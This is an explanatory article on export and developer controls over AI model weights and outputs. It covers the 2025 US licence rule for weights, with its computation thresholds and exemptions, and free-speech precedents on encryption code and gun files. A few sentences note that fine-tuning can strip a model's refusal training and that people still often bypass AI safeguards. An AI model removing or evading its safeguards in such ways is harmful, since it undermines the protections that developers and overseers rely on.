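# Controls on distributing AI model weights and sensitive model outputs

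## What model weights and outputs are, and how they pass from one party to another

Controls on distributing AI models are restrictions on who may receive a model or some of its outputs. Governments impose some of them, mostly through export law. AI developers impose others when they keep a model on their own computers or show a dangerous result only to people they have vetted. Much of the difficulty with these restrictions is that they apply to information rather than goods. A recipient can easily copy a file, and nobody can reliably get it back afterwards.

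Policy is unsettled. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list of export-controlled items. It removed them in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). China proposed export rules for large models in October 2026. Many of the arguments had already appeared in disputes among officials, programmers and scientists over encryption software, gun designs and research on dangerous viruses.

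### What weights are

A model is a computer program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on an input and returns a result, such as a paragraph of text or an image. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule issued in January of that year, describes how developers make one. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls on civilian items with military uses. Developers first design the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement, and write it as code. The model's outputs are meaningless until it is trained. During training, developers feed in large quantities of data while an algorithm measures the quality of the outputs and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how much the result of each operation counts.

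A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A toy model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, might compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training it would mean finding good values for the weights w₁ and w₂. Large models have billions of weights.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer stores in one or more files. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described training runs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. The weights are therefore the most expensive part of a model to produce, but copying them costs very little. Architectures and supporting code are often already public,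 or a competitor can reverse-engineer them with less effort than training takes, which is why BIS judged that the weights can be a model's most valuable and closely guarded element.

Anyone who holds the weights also needs code to run them and, for the largest models, a good deal of computing hardware.

### Holding the file and using the service

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with companies that host it, and everyone else uses the model as a service. Programmers usually do this through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends an input over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back the output.

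Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale of access. It starts with Google's Flamingo, which users cannot reach at all, followed by Midjourney v7, an image generator that people can use only through a particular application or interface. Anthropic's Claude 4 is their example of API access. OpenAI's GPT-5 is one step further along because customers can also fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data, without receiving the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models.

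"Open-weight" does not mean "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Meta distributes its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with the code for running them but not the code for training them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data. But the weights are enough to use or change the model, so for most questions of control this matters less than it might seem.

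A person who holds the weights can run the model without anyone else seeing the inputs or outputs. This privacy helps a hospital protect confidential records, but it can also help someone plan a crime. An API provider can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. The holder can also fine-tune the model without asking anyone. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptations for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, and holders can delete code meant to block harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes unintentionally weakened safeguards, and they warn that standard tests often miss this.

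Finally, the holder can copy the weights and pass them on. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But this will not stop a determined person if somebody has kept a copy or posted it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version.

Closed models can also be misused. The same paper reports that people who try to bypass the safeguards of AI systems still succeed at a high rate. But a provider who discovers the method can fix a closed model for every user at once, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights.

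### Four ways of passing information on

Rules and company policies distinguish four acts. In ordinary speech all of them might count as "releasing" a model.

A developer publishes when it lets anyone at all take a copy. It usually has no idea who does so.

A developer might share a model only with chosen parties, for example by giving outside auditors full access before release or by releasing the model in stages to progressively larger groups. This restricts access only if the recipients keep the material to themselves.

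Weights can be transferred across a border, or to a foreign national, without leaving the organisation that holds them. A company makes a cross-border transfer, for example, when it copies weights to its own data centre abroad. Such transfers are routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

The remaining act is to give access to a model without handing over the weights, as an API provider does. BIS deliberately added no new restriction on API access in January 2025. Its strategy was to control where the weights were physically stored while letting people around the world keep using the models.

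One event can be more than one of these acts. A developer who posts weights on a public website both publishes them and sends them across borders. American export law treats this as publication, so under the January 2025 rule a developer could have needed a licence to send a file to one laboratory abroad but not to post the same file publicly. BIS defended the exemption by saying that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". It also noted that no known open-weight model had yet used enough training computation to meet the rule's threshold.

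### What there is to restrict

Weights are only one class of information that a government or developer might want to hold back.

| Class of information | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The numbers at the end of training | The downloadable files of DeepSeek's R1 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from earlier points in training | A copy from before the developer taught the model to refuse dangerous requests |
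| Source code and architecture | The model's design, and the human-readable programs that train or run it | The code for running Llama, which Meta distributes |
| Training methods | Know-how about getting good results from training | An unpublished technique that yields a better model from the same computation |
| Training data | The material from which the model learns | The data behind BLOOM, a model whose makers released data, code and weights |
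| Hazardous outputs | Results that could help someone do serious harm | A description of a software flaw that nobody has yet repaired |
| Outputs useful for training rivals | Results from which another model can learn | Records of a model's step-by-step reasoning on thousands of problems |

Outputs need separate treatment because users of a service normally receive them. A developer can keep its weights secure and still release something dangerous through the model's answers. A competitor can also train its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation, which can cost the developer a commercial advantage.

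### The parts of an export control

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before an item, software or technical information goes to a foreign place or person. The terms below are American.

The Commerce Department maintains the Commerce Control List, which identifies controlled items ("listed items"), and can require licences to export them, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the entry for the weights of advanced closed models was ECCN 4E091. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) accompany the list. A licence permits particular transactions, and officials can attach conditions to it.

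Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, any transmission out of the United States is an export, including sending a file over the internet. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the regulation treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It can happen without a file transfer, through activities such as the demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits listed in Boston College's *Key Definitions*, guidance for people at the university. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, people with a protected status, or fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

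A strict deemed-export rule could require an AI laboratory with staff from many countries to apply for licences repeatedly in the course of ordinary work. BIS avoided most of this in January 2025 by exempting people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 other listed places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. An employer based elsewhere also qualified if its ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of those places.

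An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under a presumption of approval, they start from granting the licence, and in a case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. For model weights, the Bureau had chosen a presumption of denial for most destinations, arguing that a single diversion could give a hostile group permanent use of the model and that further copying would then be hard to stop.

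The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from the EAR, with some exceptions, unclassified technology or software that has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This publication exclusion covers material in an open library. It also covers material on a website open to the public, according to *Publicly Available*, compliance guidance from SLAC, an American national laboratory. In the 1990s, programmers and the US government fought over the limits of this exclusion for encryption code.

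The wording is open to some dispute for models like Llama, which anyone can obtain if they accept Meta's conditions. In January 2025, BIS treated "open-weight" and "published" as nearly equivalent, which suggests it did not think ordinary licence terms stopped a model from counting as published. A court might read the wording more strictly.

The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over certain items made abroad with American technology. A chip from a foreign factory can need an American licence because the factory used American tools. In January 2025 BIS extended this reasoning to model weights. It had found that many foreign developers trained their models on chips produced directly with US technology, so it claimed jurisdiction over the weights of the most advanced closed models trained on such chips. A company with no American staff or offices could in principle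 have needed a US licence to export its own model. That claim lapsed with the rest of the weights control, but BIS kept the rule worldwide for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster noted.

### Who imposes the restriction

Government orders are the most visible source of restrictions. A government can restrict an item for everyone by listing it, or it can direct an order at one firm. BIS, for example, sometimes uses an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified transactions.

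Developers often restrict their weights more tightly than regulation does. A company that never lets its weights leave its own servers, whether for commercial reasons, fear of misuse, or both, restricts them more than the 2025 export rule would have. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself observed that developers already held the most advanced closed weights closely. Much of the practical control over advanced AI therefore lies with a few firms, which can change their minds without consulting anyone.

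Contracts and platform terms are the remaining source of controls. A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids some uses, a hosting site can ban models that people have modified for harmful purposes, and an API provider can forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs. A provider can cut off an API customer who breaks its terms, but a developer cannot revoke access to weights that someone has already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

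Comparing restrictions this different requires identifying what information each one covers, what act triggers it, what it exempts and who decides. The January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. It applied to exports and later transfers abroad, exempted published weights, and left decisions on applications to Commerce Department officials. When a developer keeps the same weights secret, the restriction covers the same file, but the company decides for itself, and giving a copy to a nearby laboratory is as much a breach as sending one overseas.

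## Encryption code and gun files: can publishing information require a licence?

The publication exclusion is a regulation, so officials can usually narrow it without asking Congress. If they required developers to get a licence before posting weights publicly, the main legal obstacle would be the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech. Since the 1970s, American officials have tried to stop people publishing encryption programs, files for 3D-printing guns and an article about the hydrogen bomb. They lost some of these disputes and abandoned others, and the courts still disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

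### How courts judge limits on speech

A court has to decide whether the First Amendment applies, because it doesn't cover most conduct, even conduct that teaches. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, used the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of bank robbery, which nobody has a constitutional right to commit even though it may be the most instructive way to teach the crime. Code is hard to classify because the same lines can explain a method to a reader and make a machine carry it out.

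If the First Amendment does apply, much depends on how the government restricts the speech. A prior restraint, such as a court order or a licence requirement, stops speech before it happens instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. Courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints. They are especially suspicious of licences that officials can refuse for almost any reason, since people may censor themselves rather than apply.

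Courts also ask whether the restriction depends on the message. A ban on leaflets criticising the army is content-based, while a limit on the volume of loudspeakers is content-neutral. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which governments win far more often. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

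### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public documents and interviews.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which controls Restricted Data, a category of information Congress had created in a 1946 act. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless officials have declassified the data. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which lawyers call being "born secret". The government argued that this applied even to data a private citizen had produced.

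In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, and that nobody could undo the harm if it did. The magazine appealed, but that September, before the appeal was decided, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

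No appeals court decided whether the government can treat a private person's ideas as born secret. The case is still the nearest American precedent for controlling information because of its subject, regardless of who produced it. A company that trains a model with its own money is in a position similar to Morland's. But the judge could rely on a statute written for one narrow and exceptionally dangerous subject. Even so, his order failed once a second person had worked out the same ideas.

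### Encryption code

Export law developed differently, partly because the government's own lawyers had doubts. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists outside government to get permission before publishing ideas about cryptography. In 1984 the State Department removed its language on approval before publication. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify what it needed to keep secret. The publication exclusion in today's export rules reflects the same policy.

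Officials made an exception for encryption software. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, two programs and, later, a set of English instructions. Judge Fletcher recounted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of these forms. The department withdrew its claim that the paper required a licence only after he sued.

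The Commerce Department took over civilian encryption in December 1996 with rules that were nearly as strict. Posting a program on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep it from people abroad. The ordinary exception for publicly available software didn't apply. Anyone could export source code printed in a book, but the same code on a floppy disk needed a licence, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Officials judged each application on whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Courts could not review the final decision.

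The government worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use good encryption to hide messages that American intelligence agencies could otherwise read.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Fletcher distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the machine instructions that a computer translates it into. She found that cryptographers used source code to express scientific ideas. She therefore held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, and that it was unconstitutional because officials had boundless discretion and the procedure had too few safeguards. She gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was a tool for building encryption machines, even if academics also used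 it for other purposes.

On 30 September, less than five months after the ruling, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place, so the opinion people most often cite for the slogan "code is speech" has no legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but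 musicians use to communicate.

Martin left open whether Junger could post the programs and sent the case back to the lower court. He wrote that what the code could do still mattered when a court weighed the government's reasons for restricting it. Under intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them directly and materially. National security might justify the restriction, but the evidence didn't settle whether it did.

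By then the Commerce Department had relaxed the rules. From January 2000, programmers could post encryption source code without a licence if they sent officials a copy or the web address. In 2021 the department dropped this notice requirement for published code that used standard cryptography. The AAUP, an association of university professors that had filed a brief supporting Junger, said that the concerns about academic freedom remained even though the government had eased some restrictions.

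Treating code as speech may give it little protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate with one another through code, including object code, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

### Gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for making the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take the files down while it decided whether the arms export rules covered them. Wilson complied, but other people had already copied the files.

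The company sued in 2015. A trial judge refused to let it publish while the case continued, and a divided Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in 2016. The appeals court thought the risk to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech, and left the First Amendment question open. In 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay about $40,000 of its legal costs. A group of states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement on 31 July, after the files had been back online for a few days.

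When the Commerce Department took over export controls on most civilian firearms in 2020, it made an exception to the rule that published information is free of export control. A file posted online remains controlled if it is ready for use in a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a gun or its frame or receiver. Lawsuits delayed the exception until 2021. The exception is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to restrict weights, because officials kept the general rule for published information while controlling one kind of file that operates a machine.

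The longest legal dispute has been with New Jersey. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person there digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed now screens its visitors and refuses to send the files to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. Its lawsuit moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years before the Third Circuit decided it on 12 February 2026.

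Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment can cover code but doesn't cover purely functional code. She rejected the comparison with a musical score, since playing music is always expressive and running a program often isn't. She thought navigational charts were a better comparison: they convey information, but courts have treated them more like a compass than a book. A court should look at five things:

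- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what it is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The company lost because it had told the court too little about its files. Its complaint listed file formats and included text documents about gun laws, though the New Jersey statute did not restrict such documents. The company also turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore never decided whether the files for printing a gun are speech.

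Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that the appeals courts now disagree about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit treats source code as speech and considers its function later, when judging the restriction. The Third Circuit considers function before deciding whether the First Amendment applies. The justices requested a response from New Jersey, which filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices had not acted on the petition by 2 December (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*).

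Other courts may decide the question sooner. In February 2026, California officials sued Gatalog, an online library whose files can produce more than 150 guns and accessories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026). A designer of such files brought his own case in Florida, where the judge adopted the Third Circuit's five factors and refused him temporary protection. According to AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), his side has since described the files as digital sculptures full of political satire. His side also stresses that a user must run other software and make many choices before printing anything. It appears to be trying to supply the detail that Defense Distributed left out.

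### Are weights speech?

In 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked for public comments on open-weight models. Civil-society groups and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might find export controls on publishing weights unconstitutional, and cited the encryption cases. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who generally supports open-source models, replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that those cases did not extend that far.

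Kerr argues that courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He compares the Python code for a toy model with its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the list of numbers means, and the list for a real model runs to gigabytes. Kerr also argues that weights are not speech merely because people can learn about a model by examining them, since people can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart, and a padlock is not speech.

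The Third Circuit's factors, which came two years later, mostly support Rozenshtein's argument. Weights are closer to object code than to source code. People generally use them by loading them onto chips to get outputs.

Researchers study weights, although they cannot read them directly. They use software to look for the parts of a model that respond to a particular idea, or to see what fine-tuning has changed, and they share copies so that others can check the results. Biologists also need software to make sense of a DNA sequence. Rozenshtein anticipates this comparison with scientific data and answers that the primary use of weights is still to run a model.

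That answer is weaker now than when he gave it. Krause asked about the use of code that a regulation burdens, not about what most people do with the code. A university group that publishes an altered model alongside a paper might therefore have a good claim, while a company sending the same file to a customer has none. But the padlock objection still applies. A virologist can learn a great deal from a virus sample, yet mailing one to a colleague isn't speech. The research argument is probably a better case for exempting some researchers than for giving everyone a right to publish weights.

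A better argument against Rozenshtein is that people use language models to write and to find things out, so a government that restricts the models also restricts what people can say and read. This argument holds even if nobody reads the weights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper used by large newspapers, even though ink has no message of its own. Paradis (2024) makes a related argument for strict scrutiny of rules on language models, based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment's protection for editors extends to social media companies when they select and arrange users' posts. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that developers make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse.

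Rozenshtein concedes part of this. He says the government could not ban a video game just because its file is object code, and that limits on weights might violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models. But he replies that most people use models through a service and don't need the weights. That is true of someone who wants help with a letter, but a novelist whose provider refuses to write violent scenes, or a political group that wants a model with different views from its developer's, may need the weights to change how the model behaves.

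If a court accepted this argument, how strictly it reviewed a licensing rule would depend partly on what triggered the licence. A court could well treat a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training as content-neutral, because it has nothing to do with what the model writes. If the trigger were instead a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen, the rule would depend partly on the content of the model's answers, and a challenger would ask for strict scrutiny. Even under intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to show that the licence reduced a real danger, which would be difficult if people could download a similar model from a foreign website. The rule would also need clear standards, deadlines and court review to avoid the faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules.

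Rozenshtein is probably right that there is no general right to distribute weights, but that doesn't mean the government could require a licence for every publication. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, writers who disagreed about the merits of a California safety bill agreed that the First Amendment case against it was weak. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) took the opposite view of limits on publishing open models. The January 2025 export rule avoided the dispute by exempting published weights.

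As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether model weights are protected speech, although an unreported trial court order could easily have escaped notice. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, were still exploring the question in April. A customer's lawsuit over the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 concerns access to the model, not a right to publish its weights.

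### Text that a model produces

A model's answer in English is much easier to recognise as speech than a file of weights, but it is less clear who is speaking. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that nobody is, because a model has no intention to communicate. On their view, its output isn't speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Bartholdi argues that the source doesn't matter, because Americans have a right to encounter ideas and judge them for themselves. *Of Slop and Swarms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says it is still unsettled when the First Amendment protects machine-made material with no meaningful human contribution.

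Bartholdi's argument is stronger for ordinary text. A reader can learn from a paragraph or disagree with it without knowing how it was produced, and someone who puts a model's answer in a pamphlet is speaking for themselves. Text therefore has a stronger claim to protection than weights do, but the claim is weaker when the output is a program. Krause noted that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. A court would presumably consider a program's purpose and use whether a model or a person wrote it.

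Some controls apply even to readable text. The government's position in the *Progressive* case implies that if a model produced an accurate design for a hydrogen bomb, the design would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen. The First Amendment limits only the government, so a developer can withhold a dangerous answer, or its model's weights, without a court's permission.

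## The United States licence requirement for model weights, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List as ECCN 4E091. The entry was a short part of a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that dealt mainly with chips. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and 18 months later BIS removed the entry.

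BIS never enforced the control, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice. But its text shows which questions officials have to settle when they try to require a licence for a file that anyone can copy.

### Which weights the entry covered

The entry covered the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. The Bureau of Industry and Security required developers to count the operations in the main training run and in later training such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

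BIS illustrated the arithmetic with a simple network of N weights. Running one piece of training data through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. A network like this with 500 billion weights, trained on 34 trillion pieces of text, would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations to train, just over the threshold.

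Officials wanted to control the most capable models and used training computation as a proxy for capability. They cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation generally perform better. They set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored models trained with less computation all over the world, and foreign developers offered such models too. They expected the next generation of models to make attacks on national security significantly easier. BIS promised to consider better measures of capability if any became available.

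A company could try to get around a limit on computation by training a large model and then using its outputs to train a smaller one. Under the BIS rule, if more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. Suppose a company used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, mostly on unpublished outputs from a model with unpublished weights that had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The new model would count as at least 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and would need a licence, although neither training run reached the threshold by itself.

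### Who needed a licence

Anyone sending covered weights to any foreign country, or transferring them between companies within one, needed a licence unless an exception applied.

The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of the 18 other places on BIS's list. They could receive weights without a licence in most of the world, though not in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The regulation set a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the listed places, although one passage in BIS's explanation applied that presumption to every application. The list left out Israel, India, Switzerland and Poland, even though Poland belongs to NATO.

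Companies using the exception had to store the weights securely, under conditions reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation. The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, in a facility that vetted its staff and met strict federal standards for cloud security. The company also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the whole file through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a 200-gigabyte model, that limit is about 13 kilobytes a second. Any popular service sends out far more than that, so in practice nearly every useful connection would have needed such an API.

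The exemption for deemed exports covered only "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed places. An American laboratory could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence, but might have needed one for a visiting researcher employed by a Chinese university.

BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to weights trained abroad by treating a data centre as a factory, the chips as its major components and the weights as its product. If the chips were on the American control list and subject to American jurisdiction, so were the weights. Fine-tuning or compressing the model later on other chips did not change this. Some transfers under American jurisdiction did not need a licence, and a French company could have sent its model to a German one under the exception. But a Polish company that trained a covered model in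 Warsaw would have needed a licence to pass it to another Polish company in the same city, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. American officials would probably have struggled to detect such a transfer.

An American cloud company might train a model in Ohio for the US subsidiary of an Indian company and give the subsidiary the weights. The weights are still in the United States at that point, but the subsidiary might well send them to India. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a contract as a warning sign and to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A company that ignored the risk might itself have aided a violation.

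### What the entry left out

BIS excluded three kinds of weights that would otherwise have met the threshold.

The entry did not apply to model weights that a developer had published within the meaning of the ordinary publication exclusion, however much computation was used to train the model.

The control excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a threshold based on the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. It described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, but the entry itself compared amounts of computation. To set the threshold, officials would look at how the best open-weight model scored on widely used benchmarks and estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Later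 improvements in training methods were not supposed to lower the threshold once it was set. A company could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had issued any. It could also ask BIS for a ruling on its own model.

**Modest changes to published models.** If a company trained an open-weight model further and kept the result secret, the new weights stayed outside the control as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation of the rule but as 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the control list entry. The ten per cent test for machine-generated data was separate.

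The entry did not make clear what the 25 per cent was a percentage of. It referred to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but it contained two notes with that number. One defined what counts as an operation. Under that note, the allowance would be a quarter of the operations used to train a model, though it is unclear whether that meant the original model or the altered one. The other set out the computation needed to match the best published model. BIS called this second note "Note 2" throughout its explanation, so officials probably meant that one. On that reading, the allowance would have grown as open models improved.

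### Three invented models

Suppose the strongest published model, Alder, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and officials agree that a competitor using the best published methods would need the same number to match it.

Birch is a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It is controlled because that figure exceeds both the basic threshold of 10²⁶ and the 2 × 10²⁶ needed to match Alder, and because Birch is not based on any published model. Its American developer can send the weights to a Japanese company with a secure data centre, but would probably not get a licence to send them to an Indian one.

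Cedar is also closed. Its developer used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model meets the basic threshold. But that is less than a competitor would need to match Alder, so Cedar's developer can export it without a licence under this entry.

Dogwood began as a copy of Alder. A company used another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train it on private engineering data and has kept the new weights secret. The total is 2.4 × 10²⁶, too high for the exclusion that applied to Cedar. But the limit on extra training is 5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of Alder's 2 × 10²⁶, because that is higher than the fixed allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁵. Dogwood's extra training is within this limit, so the company can export the weights. The result is the same however one reads the reference to Note 2.

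### Publishing as a way out

Birch's developer could have escaped the control by posting the weights online. Under a general clause in the regulation, its security guidelines did not prevent "intentional publication". A public download would give a terrorist group the same permanent access that BIS had cited to justify its presumption of denial.

Few companies would give away a leading model just to avoid an export licence. The exemption for published weights mattered more to a developer that was undecided about publishing or whose business did not depend on selling access. Publishing would also have helped the developer's competitors. If matching Birch took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer have needed a licence once Birch was public.

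A foreign developer could have had the same effect, because the comparison was with the best published model from any country. If a Chinese company had released a model that took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the control would have stopped applying to Birch without any decision by American officials. BIS accepted this. It expected increasingly powerful models to be available from foreign sources and thought controls on models behind the leading edge would be ineffective. The control therefore covered only closed models that were more powerful than the best open one, and would have covered none if open developers had caught up.

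But the wording did not quite achieve this, because it measured the gap between models in computation. A foreign developer might find a much more efficient way to train models, publish the method and release a model as good as Birch that took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations needed to match the best published model could then be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the basic threshold. In that case the exclusion would free nothing, and Birch's developer would still need a licence to export Birch even though anyone could download an equally good model. A foreign release of the same quality that needed far more computation would have removed the control.

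### The case for the control and the case against it

The argument for 4E091 started from the controls on chips. A government can restrict the chips a rival needs to train advanced AI, but this achieves little if the rival can obtain the finished weights. BIS thought the rest of a model would be useless to a rival without the weights. It also worried that people with the weights would remove the model's safeguards. Slowing the spread of each new generation of models would give officials time to understand its risks before the weights were available worldwide.

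The Commerce Department under President Trump called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted the United States to remain at the forefront of AI innovation. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies had protested about the rule's effects. These objections were to the framework as a whole, which mostly concerned chips. BIS had expected the entire rule to require only about 800 extra submissions from exporters, but that estimate does not account for sales that companies never attempt.

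The objections specific to the weights control are stronger. Developers already guarded their most advanced closed weights, so the entry mostly forbade transfers they had little wish to make. Theft was the bigger danger, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The threshold, fixed at 10²⁶ operations, would also have covered more models as training runs grew, unless open models grew with them.

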